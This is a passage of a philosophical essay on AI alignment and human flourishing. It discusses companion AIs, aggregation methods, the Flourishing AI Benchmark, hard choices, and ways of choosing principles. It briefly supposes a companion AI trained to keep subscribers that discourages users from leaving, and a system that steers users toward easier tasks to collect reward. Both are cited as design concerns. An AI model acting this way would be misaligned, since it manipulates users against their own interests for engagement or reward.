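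Railton's reply carries over fairly well as engineering advice. He treats the question of which way of thinking produces the best results as empirical, and he points out that calculation takes time and can go wrong. If a widower writes that he has swallowed all his tablets, the companion should tell him to call an ambulance without first comparing expected benefits.

The reply also suggests judging the company by whether it could tell users its reasons without embarrassment, as Juan can tell Linda his wider reasons. A company could tell users that it will keep the companion's manner as long as it helps them, but would have more trouble saying that it will do so as long as they keep paying. The two policies produce the same conversations until someone is ready to stop using the companion and go back to her choir. A system trained to help would then encourage her, while one trained to keep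 subscribers might give her reasons to stay home.

But Juan's devotion is more stable than an AI companion's. He goes to see Linda even when his own principles favour the well. A company can replace a companion's habits overnight, so a widow could suddenly lose the one that comforted her. Making the habits harder to change isn't clearly an improvement. Railton points out that love can make a spouse grossly overprotective, and that some distance can then be part of real affection. If a companion became overprotective, its designers would need to be able to correct it.

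Part of the reply may not apply to AI systems at all. Railton argued that a wider aim need not undermine a person's love. If a system has no concern for anyone, there is no concern for its design goal to undermine, and users can only ask whether its developers cared what happened to users.

### Does compassion benefit the compassionate?

A defender of interests could include compassion by saying it is good for the person who has it. Hooker considers this claim about virtue in general in *Does Moral Virtue Constitute a Benefit to the Agent?* Most of the paper is about objective list theories, on which virtue might benefit a person even if it brought her no pleasure and nothing she wanted.

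Brad Hooker proposes testing whether something is an important good by asking whether we feel sorry for people whose lives lack it. We pity a man who has no friends, but we don't seem to pity a prosperous swindler merely because he is dishonest. Hooker concludes that virtue doesn't belong on a list of such goods as a separate item.

The swindler is hard to judge because anger at what he has done may crowd out pity. Suppose instead that a woman's son has grown up callous. He is rich and cheerful, and he has never hurt anyone she knows. She may well grieve for him, and on Darwall's theory a loving mother's view should count for more than a stranger's. But she might be grieving over something other than his callousness, such as his lack of close friends. Friendship requires concern for another person's sake, so someone with no compassion at all would miss a good that appears on almost every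 list of what is good for people. But a gangster can be tender with his friends, so the value of friendship gives the son a reason to care about a few people, not about strangers.

Virtue ethicists often hold that a person needs the virtues in order to flourish. The obvious objection is that some good people have miserable lives and some bad ones do very well. Rosalind Hursthouse answers by comparing virtue to a doctor's advice to give up smoking, exercise regularly and drink less. Some people who follow this advice fall ill anyway, and some heavy smokers live to ninety, but the doctor is still right. Similarly, virtue could give a person the best chance of flourishing without guaranteeing it.

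This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but by itself it recommends compassion much as the newspaper recommended helping the neighbours. Darwall's version avoids this. Following Aristotle, he argues that the best life for a person consists largely of activities in which she appreciates things of real worth. Parents often say that bringing up their children was among the most satisfying experiences of their lives, and he thinks this is partly because they came to appreciate how much each child matters. A father gets this benefit by attending to his daughter, and would get less of it if he attended to the benefit instead. So compassion may be good for the person who has it, even though she loses her compassion if she practises it for that reason.

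Justice fits this account less well. A juror who holds out for an unpopular defendant may lose sleep, receive abusive letters and gain little in return. She might appreciate the importance of what she is doing, which Darwall could count as a benefit, but it seems a small one by comparison. She owes the defendant a fair verdict whether or not giving it improves her life.

### Three things AI might do about suffering

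Irena is lying awake in a hospital ward at three in the morning, frightened about her operation. A tablet beside her bed has an AI system on it. Her son is asleep at home, forty minutes away, because she told him not to come.

If the hospital set up the system to relieve suffering, the system should do whatever will calm Irena fastest, such as talking to her about her garden or asking the nurse for something to help her sleep. The hospital can check whether this works by asking patients how they feel. An account based on interests easily covers this aim, since fear is bad for Irena on almost any theory of what her interests are.

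A hospital might also want the system to support people's compassion for one another. The system could then ask Irena whether she would like her son there in the morning after all, and help her write to him. She might be frightened for longer, but he would have the chance to sit with her. The difference between the two aims would show if the tablets became so good that visitors stopped coming and patients were just as calm as before. A hedonist would see no loss, unless the visitors had enjoyed coming. Someone whose list of goods includes friendship would say that both Irena and her son had lost something. A pluralist could add that it is worse in itself for people to care less about each other.

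Researchers would have to measure the effect on people's relationships separately from comfort, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their study of sycophantic AI.

The remaining aim is for the system to be compassionate itself. This would matter most with a patient who has no visitors, never fills in the ratings form and won't remember the conversation the next morning. A compassionate system would treat him as patiently as it treats Irena. Designers can test for that patience, but whether it amounts to compassion depends on what compassion is. Darwall's kind of care includes being sad on someone's behalf, so a system that felt nothing wouldn't have it, even if it did everything a caring nurse would do. A hospital can pursue the other two aims without settling this question, and it doesn't need to tell patients that the tablet cares about them.

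### The same words from a person or a machine

If patients wanted only comforting words, it shouldn't matter who wrote them. Psychologists can test this by keeping a reply the same and changing who is said to have written it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues describe nine such studies with 6,282 participants in total. Participants received sympathetic AI-written replies. The researchers told some of them that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI.

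Participants who thought a person had replied found the message more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected the person had used AI to help. When given a choice of whom to hear from, those seeking emotional engagement tended to choose a person.

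Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht reported what looks like the opposite result in the same year, in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In four experiments with 556 participants, people rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including replies by trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. But here the AI and the humans had written different replies, so the AI's may simply have been better. The raters were also judging replies to other people's troubles. They may have cared mostly about the wording, while someone receiving a reply may care more about who wrote it.

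The studies by Rubin and colleagues are therefore better evidence that people value the care behind the words. They aren't conclusive, because a human reply also takes somebody's time, and some participants may just have disliked AI. Nor do they show that people are better off when the care is real. The participants who felt most supported were deceived, much like Kagan's businessman, because a machine had written the messages they thought came from a person. A hedonist who looked only at their ratings would have a reason to put a human name on every reply. Anyone who thinks those participants were missing something has to say that being cared for is good for people apart from how it feels.

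## What happens when the many dimensions conflict

Even if being cared for is good for a person regardless of how it feels, it is only one of several goods, and people can't always have them all. Leon is eighty-three and can no longer manage the stairs to his flat. One care home, the Elms, has excellent nurses, but he would know nobody there. Another, the Quay, has fewer nurses, but two of his oldest friends live there. His daughter asks an AI assistant which home would be better for him.

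Critics complain that defenders of interests reduce everything to amounts of one thing. Defenders reply that goods such as health and friendship differ in kind, but this reply works less well when somebody has to choose between them. If the assistant recommends the Quay, it seems to have decided that the company there is worth more than the nursing at the Elms, and a critic can say that it has measured the two goods on one scale after all.

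### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose the assistant scores each home from 0 to 100, first for health and then for company. The Elms gets (90, 40) and the Quay gets (81, 49). An isolation unit, where residents never catch infections because they never meet anyone, gets (100, 0). The assistant could combine the scores in at least four ways.

| Method | Elms (90, 40) | Quay (81, 49) | Isolation unit (100, 0) | What designers assume if they use it |
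|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 65 | 65 | 50 | A point of company is always worth a point of health |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 63 | 0 | Equal percentage changes matter equally |
| Strict priority for health | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | No amount of company makes up for any loss of health |
| Partial ordering | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | A gain in one good never settles whether a loss in the other is worth it |

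In a weighted sum, a home with health h and company c scores wh + (1 − w)c, where w is the weight on health. If w is 0.5, the Elms and the Quay tie, because the Quay has 9 points less health and 9 points more company. Any higher weight favours the Elms and any lower weight favours the Quay, so the designers settle Leon's case when they choose w. They also fix one rate of exchange between health and company for everyone, whether a person has plenty of company or none. If they set w at 0.9, the isolation unit wins with 90 points to the Elms' 85.

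The assistant gets the geometric mean by multiplying the two scores and taking the square root. The Quay now scores 63 and the Elms 60, while the isolation unit falls from 50 to 0. Moving from the Elms to the Quay would lower Leon's health score by 10 per cent and raise his company score by 22.5 per cent. One more point of company is worth 2.25 points of health at the Elms, where company is scarce, but only about 1.65 at the Quay. An extra unit of many goods is plausibly worth more when the good is scarce, since the first friend in a new place probably matters more than the tenth.

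The geometric mean is less believable when a score is zero. It would give a healthy, contented hermit's life a value of zero, the same as the life of someone with neither company nor health. The ranking also depends on where the designers set the zero. If they decided that even the loneliest resident has some company, and added 100 points to every home's company score, the Elms would win by 112 to 110, even though the differences between the homes hadn't changed. The ranking from a weighted sum doesn't depend on where zero is, but it does depend on the units. If the designers scored company out of 200 and kept the weights equal, the Quay would win by 89.5 to 85.

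The geometric mean still reduces different goods to a single number, even if it seems to respect the differences between them. Its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the scores, so it amounts to a weighted sum on a logarithmic scale. Someone who objects that weighted sums erase the differences between people's values should have much the same objection to the geometric mean.

An assistant that gives strict priority to health considers company only to break ties. Treating company this way seems wrong, though Rawls ranks basic rights ahead of wealth in the same way, and Ross placed virtue above pleasure. Strict priority ranks every option without putting the goods on a common scale. If the scores can be any real number between 0 and 100, no method of giving each home a single overall score can reproduce that ranking. In a milder version, the assistant rules out any home that scores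 below 80 for health and then picks the one with the most company, which is the Quay. If the minimum were 85, it would pick the Elms, so the important value judgement is where to set the minimum.

A partial ordering leaves some options unranked against each other. In its simplest form, one home ranks above another only if it is at least as good for both health and company and better for one of them. Oddly, a home that scored (99, 99) would not rank above the isolation unit, because it scores one point lower on health.

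The designers could deal with this by accepting a range of weights and ranking one home above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. If the weight on health can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the wonderful home easily beats the isolation unit, which scores at most 60. The Elms and the Quay remain unranked, because the Quay leads by 61.8 to 60 at one end of the range and the Elms leads by 70 to 68.2 at the other. But the designers still have to choose the limits of the range, which is another value judgement.

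### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

AI researchers have already had to choose between these methods. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well AI models' answers support human flourishing. Gloo, a technology company that also adapts AI models to a Christian worldview, directed the research.

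Most of the benchmark's dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. In 2017 he proposed measuring five parts of a person's life: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, goodness of character, and closeness to other people. He chose them because nearly everyone wants them and people seek each for its own sake. A longer version of his measure adds financial and material stability, which helps people keep the other five but is not an end in itself. People answer questions about their own lives, such as whether they are content with their friendships or worry about paying their monthly bills.

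Hilliard and colleagues added faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension, partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. The benchmark still gives all seven dimensions equal weight in the total, so a model's advice about money counts as much as its advice about friendship, although only friendship is supposed to be good for its own sake.

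The original benchmark has 1,229 questions. By the paper's breakdown, about 69 per cent have a fixed correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of anatomy, philosophy or world religions. The rest ask for advice, such as whether it is better to pay off debt or save. Other AI models act as judges, each playing an expert on one dimension. If a judge decides that an answer is relevant to its dimension, it marks the answer against 25 yes-or-no questions with different weights. An answer gains half a point for giving references and 2 points for unusual compassion, and loses 100 points if it would promote harmful behaviour.

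These marks form a weighted sum of at most 32.5 points, which the researchers convert to a score out of 100, counting negative totals as zero. A harmful answer always gets zero, so avoiding harm has strict priority in practice. Each dimension then receives three scores: one for the questions with fixed answers, one for advice on that dimension, and one for advice on other dimensions that its judge considered relevant. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimensions. The benchmark therefore uses three of the four methods, all but the partial ordering. A partial ordering would not have ranked OpenAI's o3 against xAI's Grok 3, because o3 scored higher overall, by 72 to 67, but Grok 3 scored slightly higher on happiness.

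Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, whose overall scores ranged from 44 to 72. None reached the researchers' target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary. On average, the models scored 81 for finances, 58 for character and only 35 for faith.

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area couldn't hide weakness in another. This lowers overall scores less than one might expect. The top model, o3, scored 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 for the other dimensions, and its overall score was 72, compared with an ordinary average of 73. But the penalty can be severe within a dimension. GPT-4o mini scored 85 and 82 for its advice on character but only 6 on the multiple-choice questions, so its score for character was 34, compared with an ordinary average of 58.

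Those multiple-choice questions describe two situations and ask which involve something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. There are four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right. A score of 6 suggests that GPT-4o mini had trouble with something about the format, since its moral advice scored 85. The geometric mean prevents high scores from masking a real weakness, but it also gives one bad measurement a lot of influence.

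Later editions have the same problem. According to Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (June 2026), GPT-5.1's accuracy on these character questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent in about six months, although the evaluation set-up hadn't changed. Its overall score fell from 83 to 79. Gloo says it will try to improve the questions. It also can't fully explain why its judges began to find many more of another model's answers relevant to faith. A difference of a few points between two models therefore doesn't mean much.

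The June 2026 edition covered 36 models, and the best of them scored 83 or 84. The average for faith was 80, compared with 35 in the original paper. This increase doesn't show that AI models have become far better at spiritual advice, because both the models and the questions have changed. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), the December edition, describes a set of 807 questions in place of the original 1,229.

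That edition also introduced a Christian version of the benchmark, which *The Flourishing AI Benchmark* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. It has the same dimensions, questions and method of combining scores, but the judges play Christian experts. In June 2026, every model scored lower on it than on the original. GPT-5.2 dropped from 82 to 78, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18 points, and the average for faith fell from 80 to 50. So two groups can agree on the dimensions and how to combine them, and still disagree considerably about which answers are good. For example, a Christian judge might mark down an answer that recommends mindfulness without mentioning prayer, while a secular judge might prefer it.

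All versions of the benchmark measure a model's answers to single questions, not what happens to the people who follow its advice. Hilliard and colleagues say that measuring those effects would require a study that followed people over time. The benchmark also doesn't really test how models handle conflicts between goods. In the paper's example, advice about retirement savings can earn credit for relationships by suggesting a conversation with the family. An answer to Leon's daughter could also do well by mentioning his health, his friends, his savings and his faith without recommending a home.

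The other values in this debate play only a small part in the benchmark. The definitions of its seven dimensions mention justice once, as one of the personal virtues that make up character, which is very different from whether a court treats defendants fairly. In the marking scheme, compassion has its own question, and a single question covers truth, love, human dignity and stewardship. Beauty is neither a dimension nor part of the marking scheme, and the closest sample question is about how to feel more attractive.

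### Hard choices and small improvements

Leon visits both homes twice and talks to the residents, but he doesn't think either the Elms or the Quay is better than the other. Then the manager of the Elms offers him a room overlooking the garden for the same price. If the two homes had been exactly equal for him, the garden room would make the Elms the better choice. Leon likes the room but is as torn as before, which suggests that the homes were not exactly equal.

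Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If two things are equally good, any improvement to one, however small, should make it better than the other. If it doesn't, they weren't equally good to begin with. For example, if two bags of flour weigh the same, adding a gram to one makes it heavier than the other.

Leon's case can be explained in several ways. One of the homes may be slightly better for him without his knowing which. Or it may be indeterminate which is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. A third possibility is that nursing and company can't be compared at all. That seems too strong, because Leon can easily compare some homes that offer different mixtures of the two. If the Quay kept forgetting to give residents their medicines, it would clearly be worse for him than the Elms, even with his friends there. It would be strange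 if a few small improvements in how its staff handled medicines then made the two homes impossible to compare.

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers another explanation, which she applies to AI in *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter for a book on AI and morality. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she criticises the assumption that values can be compared like lengths and weights, so that one must always be better than, worse than or equal to another.

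What an AI system should do depends on which explanation is correct. If Leon just lacks information, the assistant should find out more, perhaps about how often the doctor visits, but if the homes are on a par, more facts may not help. Chang wants machines to recognise such hard choices and leave them to people. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a talk she gave in Oxford in February 2025, where she said that people facing a hard choice can commit themselves to an option or drift into one. Leon could commit himself to the Quay and to being someone who stays near his friends, and on Chang's view this would give him a reason to live there that he didn't have before. If the assistant had told him that the Quay was better by 63 to 60, he might never have realised that he still had a choice to make.

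Chang claims that people can create reasons by committing themselves to an option, but only when the options are on a par. This limit addresses the suspicion that commitment could justify any choice. On her view, Leon cannot make the isolation unit the right choice by committing to it, because it is worse. Someone who rejects the claim about new reasons can still accept that Leon, and not his assistant, should choose between two reasonable homes.

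Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) agree with Chang that people can compare unlike things, but think parity would be especially difficult for robots because it is not transitive. In Leon's case, the Elms with a garden room is on a par with the Quay, and the Quay is on a par with the Elms without one, yet the two versions of the Elms are not on a par with each other. A program that sorts options by swapping neighbours could get stuck or give different answers depending on where it started.

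Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that systems pursuing several objectives at once can't identify incommensurable options because of how they work. The simple partial ordering makes this plausible. It doesn't rank the Elms against the Quay or the wonderful home against the isolation unit, but only the first pair is a hard choice. To tell the pairs apart, someone has to judge how much the differences between the options matter. Wang also thinks keeping a human in the loop isn't enough in many settings. An ambulance service, for instance, may have to choose between two calls within seconds.

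### Does every choice need a common scale?

Chang's idea of parity is controversial, but it isn't needed to show that people's preferences can have gaps. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) define a preferential gap as a pair of options where someone prefers neither but doesn't regard them as equally good. In their example, a person can stay in a democratic country where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. An AI system that gives every outcome a single reward can't represent such a gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Tan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

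They suggest modelling a human decision in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options separately for each value, as Leon does when he considers the nursing and then the company. Next, she weighs the values against each other as far as she can in that situation, and leaves some options unranked if she can't. Finally, she chooses. On this model, people weigh values for a particular purpose. A woman who trades price against taste when she buys apples needn't have a rate at which she would trade money against her friends.

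The traditional objection to gaps is that other people could exploit them. Suppose the assistant has reserved the garden room at the Elms for Leon. A broker offers to exchange it for a place at the Quay, and the assistant accepts because it doesn't rank either above the other. The broker then offers an ordinary room at the Elms for the place at the Quay, and the assistant accepts for the same reason. Leon now has a worse room than he started with. Economists call such a series of trades a money pump if the victim also pays for them, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses this kind of argument to show that rational preferences must be complete.

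Tan and colleagues answer with Elliott Thornley's proposal that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. The assistant would remember giving up the garden room and refuse the ordinary one. This is a good answer, and it removes some of the difficulty that Laitinen and Sahlgren see in parity. But it makes the assistant's choice depend on past offers as well as current ones, which some decision theorists consider irrational.

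Gaps in an AI system's ranking of outcomes could even make the system better. If a system ranks every career, it may steer people towards the ones it ranks highest before they have formed their own preferences. And if a system collects rewards from many different tasks, it has an incentive to get its user to set easier ones. Tan and colleagues propose that a system should rank outcomes within a task but not across tasks, so that it gains nothing by getting the user to switch tasks. They admit that nobody knows yet how to build this at scale.

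Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that leaving options unranked solves the problem. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A system can represent these values separately and keep every option that no other option beats on all of them, which in Leon's case means all three homes. But it must eventually pick one, and Spizzirri thinks it has three ways to do so. It can use an implicit weighting, which brings back the common measure. It can break the tie arbitrarily, but then its choice doesn't follow from anyone's values. Or it can ask a human every time, which is slow and only shows what somebody chose, which doesn't establish what they ought to choose.

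He makes a similar point about written principles. Telling a system to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when helping someone might cause harm. He mainly objects to any set of values that designers fix in advance and stop revising. He thinks there are no correct weights, so he doesn't claim that better ones would help.

The claim about implicit weighting is too quick, because finding a weight that matches a choice doesn't show that anyone used it to make the choice. If the assistant recommends the Quay, an observer can say that it acted as if health had a weight below one half. But the assistant might have tossed a coin, or chosen the Quay because Leon once promised a friend that they would grow old in the same place. Tan and colleagues point out that almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, can be described as maximising some utility function.

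People also make choices that don't require a common scale. They rule out options that fall below some minimum, give one consideration priority, keep a promise, or follow a procedure that everyone accepts. They can often compare two options without measuring either, as Leon does when he judges that friends wouldn't make up for missed medicines. A defender of interests can use any of these methods, so the complaint that interests reduce everything to one scale applies to a system that maximises a weighted sum or a geometric mean, but not to every account with many dimensions.

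An arbitrary choice between two good options also doesn't show that a system has abandoned human values. If Tasioulas is right that there can be several acceptable choices and no best one, those values rule out the isolation unit but don't determine which of the other homes the assistant should pick. If Leon asks it to pick for him, it can toss a coin and tell him so.

Spizzirri's worry is more convincing for a system that makes the same kind of choice many times. Suppose the assistant advises 10,000 families whose choices are as hard as Leon's, and always recommends the home with more nurses because that home comes first in its database. No family is badly advised, but the overall effect is the same as if the designers had given health more weight, and care homes that want residents will start turning their lounges into treatment rooms. The assistant could avoid this by picking at random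 or by asking each family what they care about most, since people like Leon's daughter have time to answer. The ambulance service has no time to ask, so its designers have to decide beforehand how to rank the calls, and the people who depend on it can reasonably ask them to explain that decision.

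## How the values people hold are put into AI systems

Some people will reject an ambulance service's ranking of calls, however carefully the service explains it. One person wants it to save as many years of life as possible, which favours the young, and another thinks a patient's age should make no difference. The service can't wait for philosophers to settle this, and Gabriel thinks the designers of AI systems don't need to wait either. He calls alignment "political not metaphysical" and thinks designers should look for principles that are fair to people who disagree.

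He doubts that any current moral theory is the whole truth, because each has very counterintuitive implications or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone found the true theory, she probably couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and argument alone, since people can reason well and still disagree about how to live. If she built the theory into a powerful AI system anyway, she would be imposing it on those who disagreed. Assigning probabilities to several theories and acting on the average wouldn't solve this problem, because reasonable people would choose different probabilities.

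If Gabriel is right, a city council can use an AI adviser without first deciding whether its library's painted ceiling has intrinsic value. The council still needs a procedure for choosing the adviser's principles, and Gabriel considers three such procedures.

### Three ways to choose principles

People can accept the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and still others because they have a good record of preventing harm. Gabriel notes that philosophers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. An AI system that refused to help a government torture a prisoner could therefore satisfy people who disagree about why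 torture is wrong.

He also considers letting each society align AI with its own principles of justice. But a society may support oppressive practices, and developers may be unable to divide a global technology neatly along national borders. Human rights avoid these problems but give incomplete guidance. Rights against violence have wide support, but they mostly prohibit actions. Rights to food, housing and health care would give a system more positive goals, but they have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals. A right to health care may require a state to open clinics, but it doesn't settle how hard an AI assistant should press its user to see a doctor.

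Consensus might also be found in the ethical codes that companies, governments and other bodies have written for AI. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 such documents, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. He isn't convinced this is real agreement. Private companies and industry wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Two people may also endorse "fairness" when one means unbiased procedures and the other means that the poor should share in the profits.

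A second procedure is to consider what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their place in society or even their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to do as much as possible for the worst off. Applied globally, it would mean that no system would count as aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people. Nobody has ever been behind the veil, so someone has to work out what people there would choose, and philosophers who favour equality tend to conclude that people would choose it.

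The remaining procedure is to combine people's actual views, using methods from social choice theory. Suppose the city asks three residents to rank its projects:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Clinics | Court | Library |
| Ben | Court | Library | Clinics |
| Cara | Library | Clinics | Court |

Most residents prefer the clinics to the court, most prefer the court to the library, and most prefer the library to the clinics. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one violates some condition that looks very mild. Gabriel therefore seems more hopeful about using discussion and votes to settle a system's basic principles than about having the system continuously add up everyone's preferences. A vote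 also gives a principle legitimacy, because people have actually endorsed it. But somebody has to decide who votes and by what rule, and a vote on the voting rule would raise the same questions.

Gabriel suggests combining the procedures and allowing for the possibility that nearly everyone is wrong, as people have been about serious injustices in the past. This is sensible but slightly awkward for his approach, because we need some standard besides the fairness of a vote to say that a fair vote reached the wrong answer. Designers may be able to avoid choosing a moral theory, but they can't treat the result of a procedure as beyond criticism.

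### Can anyone speak for the crystals?

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) explain alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They reject the view that AI should follow human intentions and the popular formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete because AI systems work in many settings and affect several people at once. For example, if a landlord asks an assistant to draft an eviction notice, the notice would help him and harm his tenant, and the formula includes no rule for weighing the help against the harm.

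Gabriel and Keeling also think these approaches are justified in the wrong way, because neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects. They think a system should follow principles that come from fair processes. On this view, the tenant is entitled to a justification even though she isn't the assistant's user.

A tunnelling machine might have to choose between two routes, one of which runs through a cavern of giant crystals that nobody will ever see. The machine can't justify its choice to the cavern, and a crystal isn't entitled to a justification. An account of alignment built on claims therefore seems to have no place for unseen beauty, although Gabriel himself lists the intrinsic value of nature among the things that an account built on interests may overlook.

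Principles for AI can include intrinsic value if we separate what a principle protects from what gives it authority. Suppose a geologist proposes a rule that machines avoid crystal caverns when a detour has no downside, and her fellow citizens vote for it. They may all believe that the crystals matter for their own sake. If so, the rule protects the crystals rather than anyone's enjoyment of them, but its authority comes from the vote.

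Gabriel's other procedures help the crystals less. Human rights protect human beings, not crystals. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know whether they will be the geologist or a man who has never thought about crystals. They might accept a detour around the cavern if it were free, because it would please her and cost him nothing. But if it cost a million pounds, they might reject it, because he could be waiting for a clinic that the money would have paid for. A principle against actions that benefit nobody could even count against the detour, although Gabriel probably has harmful actions in mind.

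So unseen beauty can influence the machine, but only if somebody speaks for it, and how much depends on how many people she persuades. The geologist may think this is backwards, since the cavern would be just as beautiful if everyone voted to drill through it. Gabriel could reply that she is free to believe this and campaign for it, but isn't entitled to have a public machine act on her belief against everyone else's. That seems right if the detour would leave other people worse off. It is less convincing if the detour wouldn't and the others merely haven't thought about it, because then nobody has a competing claim.

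### Preferences as a stand-in

Once people have chosen values, developers have to turn them into something that can guide an AI system. In most research, this means collecting preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with values and scored each on a list of questions. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Usually a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and researchers train the system to produce answers like the ones picked.

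Smart and colleagues object that this method assumes a theory of value, even if the researchers never state one. It treats values as individual, fixed and measurable on a single scale. They classify 87 per cent of the papers as maximising some measure of utility, and 91 per cent as not specifying whose values the system should follow. They also worry about "alignment without humans", where simulated people or other AI models supply the judgments because real people are slow and expensive.

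These figures probably exaggerate how narrow the field is. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers and looked for others that cited them. Three of the four have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the papers citing them were likely to use preferences. The sample also stops in 2024. Some of the scores also depended on judgment. Two readers of the same paper agreed about three times in four on whether it defined value, but only about half the time on whether its description of values was "thick", meaning rooted in the life of a particular society.

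The main criticism still seems fair, because a ranking doesn't record anyone's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Rankings also make disputes about principle look like differences of taste. One group might defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech because it attacks people's dignity. They could argue about this and perhaps change each other's minds, but a preference dataset would only show that they rank the options differently.

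### Writing principles down

Developers can instead describe in words how a system should behave. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses a list of principles called a constitution. A language model uses these principles to compare possible answers, and the developers train the system on the comparisons. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues class both as "values-as-text" because they express values in ordinary sentences, without a fixed account of what a value is.

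Written principles can cover much more than users' interests. Anthropic's early constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one of its principles is to choose the response that most supports life, liberty and personal security. These are important interests of everyone, not only the user. In 2023 the company also tried a more public method, in which Americans proposed principles and voted on each other's proposals. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists some of the statements that won support. They include that the AI should be fun, which is about the user's enjoyment; that it should address historical injustices, which has little to do with whether the user's own life goes well; and that it should state only proven facts.

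The wording of the last principle doesn't show why facts matter. People might want them because accurate answers are useful, or because they think deceiving people is wrong. Both reasons lead to the same answer to most questions, but not when the dying man asks whether his pear tree is still standing. A document can give either reason, or give none and leave the system to work one out. Checking for the word "honest" is therefore not enough to tell whether a document treats truth as an intrinsic value.

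Edelman and colleagues think text is too loose to guide a system reliably. In their example, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, and the system's principle is to be helpful. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns something, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. They say the principle doesn't settle which of these is helpful, and that the system has to interpret it again in each new situation.

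This is true of a one-line principle. But most teachers would explain the ideas without solving the problems, even though they don't have a formal definition of helpfulness either. A longer document could explain what helpfulness is for, say which principle comes first in a conflict, and work through some cases. That would make it more like the law, which Edelman and colleagues exempt from their criticism because it has precedents and rules of interpretation.

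Their argument that mistakes are hard to repair is stronger. If a system gives dangerous medical advice, its developers may not know whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe", or combined the two badly. They might add a sentence about safety and find that the system now refuses to discuss medicine at all. Written principles can also include slogans. Someone who contributes "Family Values" to a public constitution may be thinking about how to bring up children, or may just be showing which political side she is on.

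### The moral graph

In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues proposed a more structured method called Moral Graph Elicitation. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, if you want a restaurant where you and an old friend can talk intimately, that criterion is a value because it reflects something you cherish about friendship. You will also want the restaurant to be open, but that isn't a value. They admit that the distinction is a little vague.

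The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and gave them a choice of three difficult requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Each participant discussed with GPT-4 how a chatbot should respond to the request they chose.

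GPT-4 questioned each participant to find out what they would pay attention to in responding. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, or about a time when the person had lived by it. It then removed anything that was only a means to something else and put the rest on a "values card", with a title and a short summary. One card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience, and another about helping her decide without pushing any agenda. The process produced a card for 97 per cent of participants, and the researchers had 85 values after merging duplicates.

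The researchers next asked which values were wiser. They defined value A as wiser than value B in a given context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Where a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 100 arrows, each with a context attached, such as advising someone in distress.

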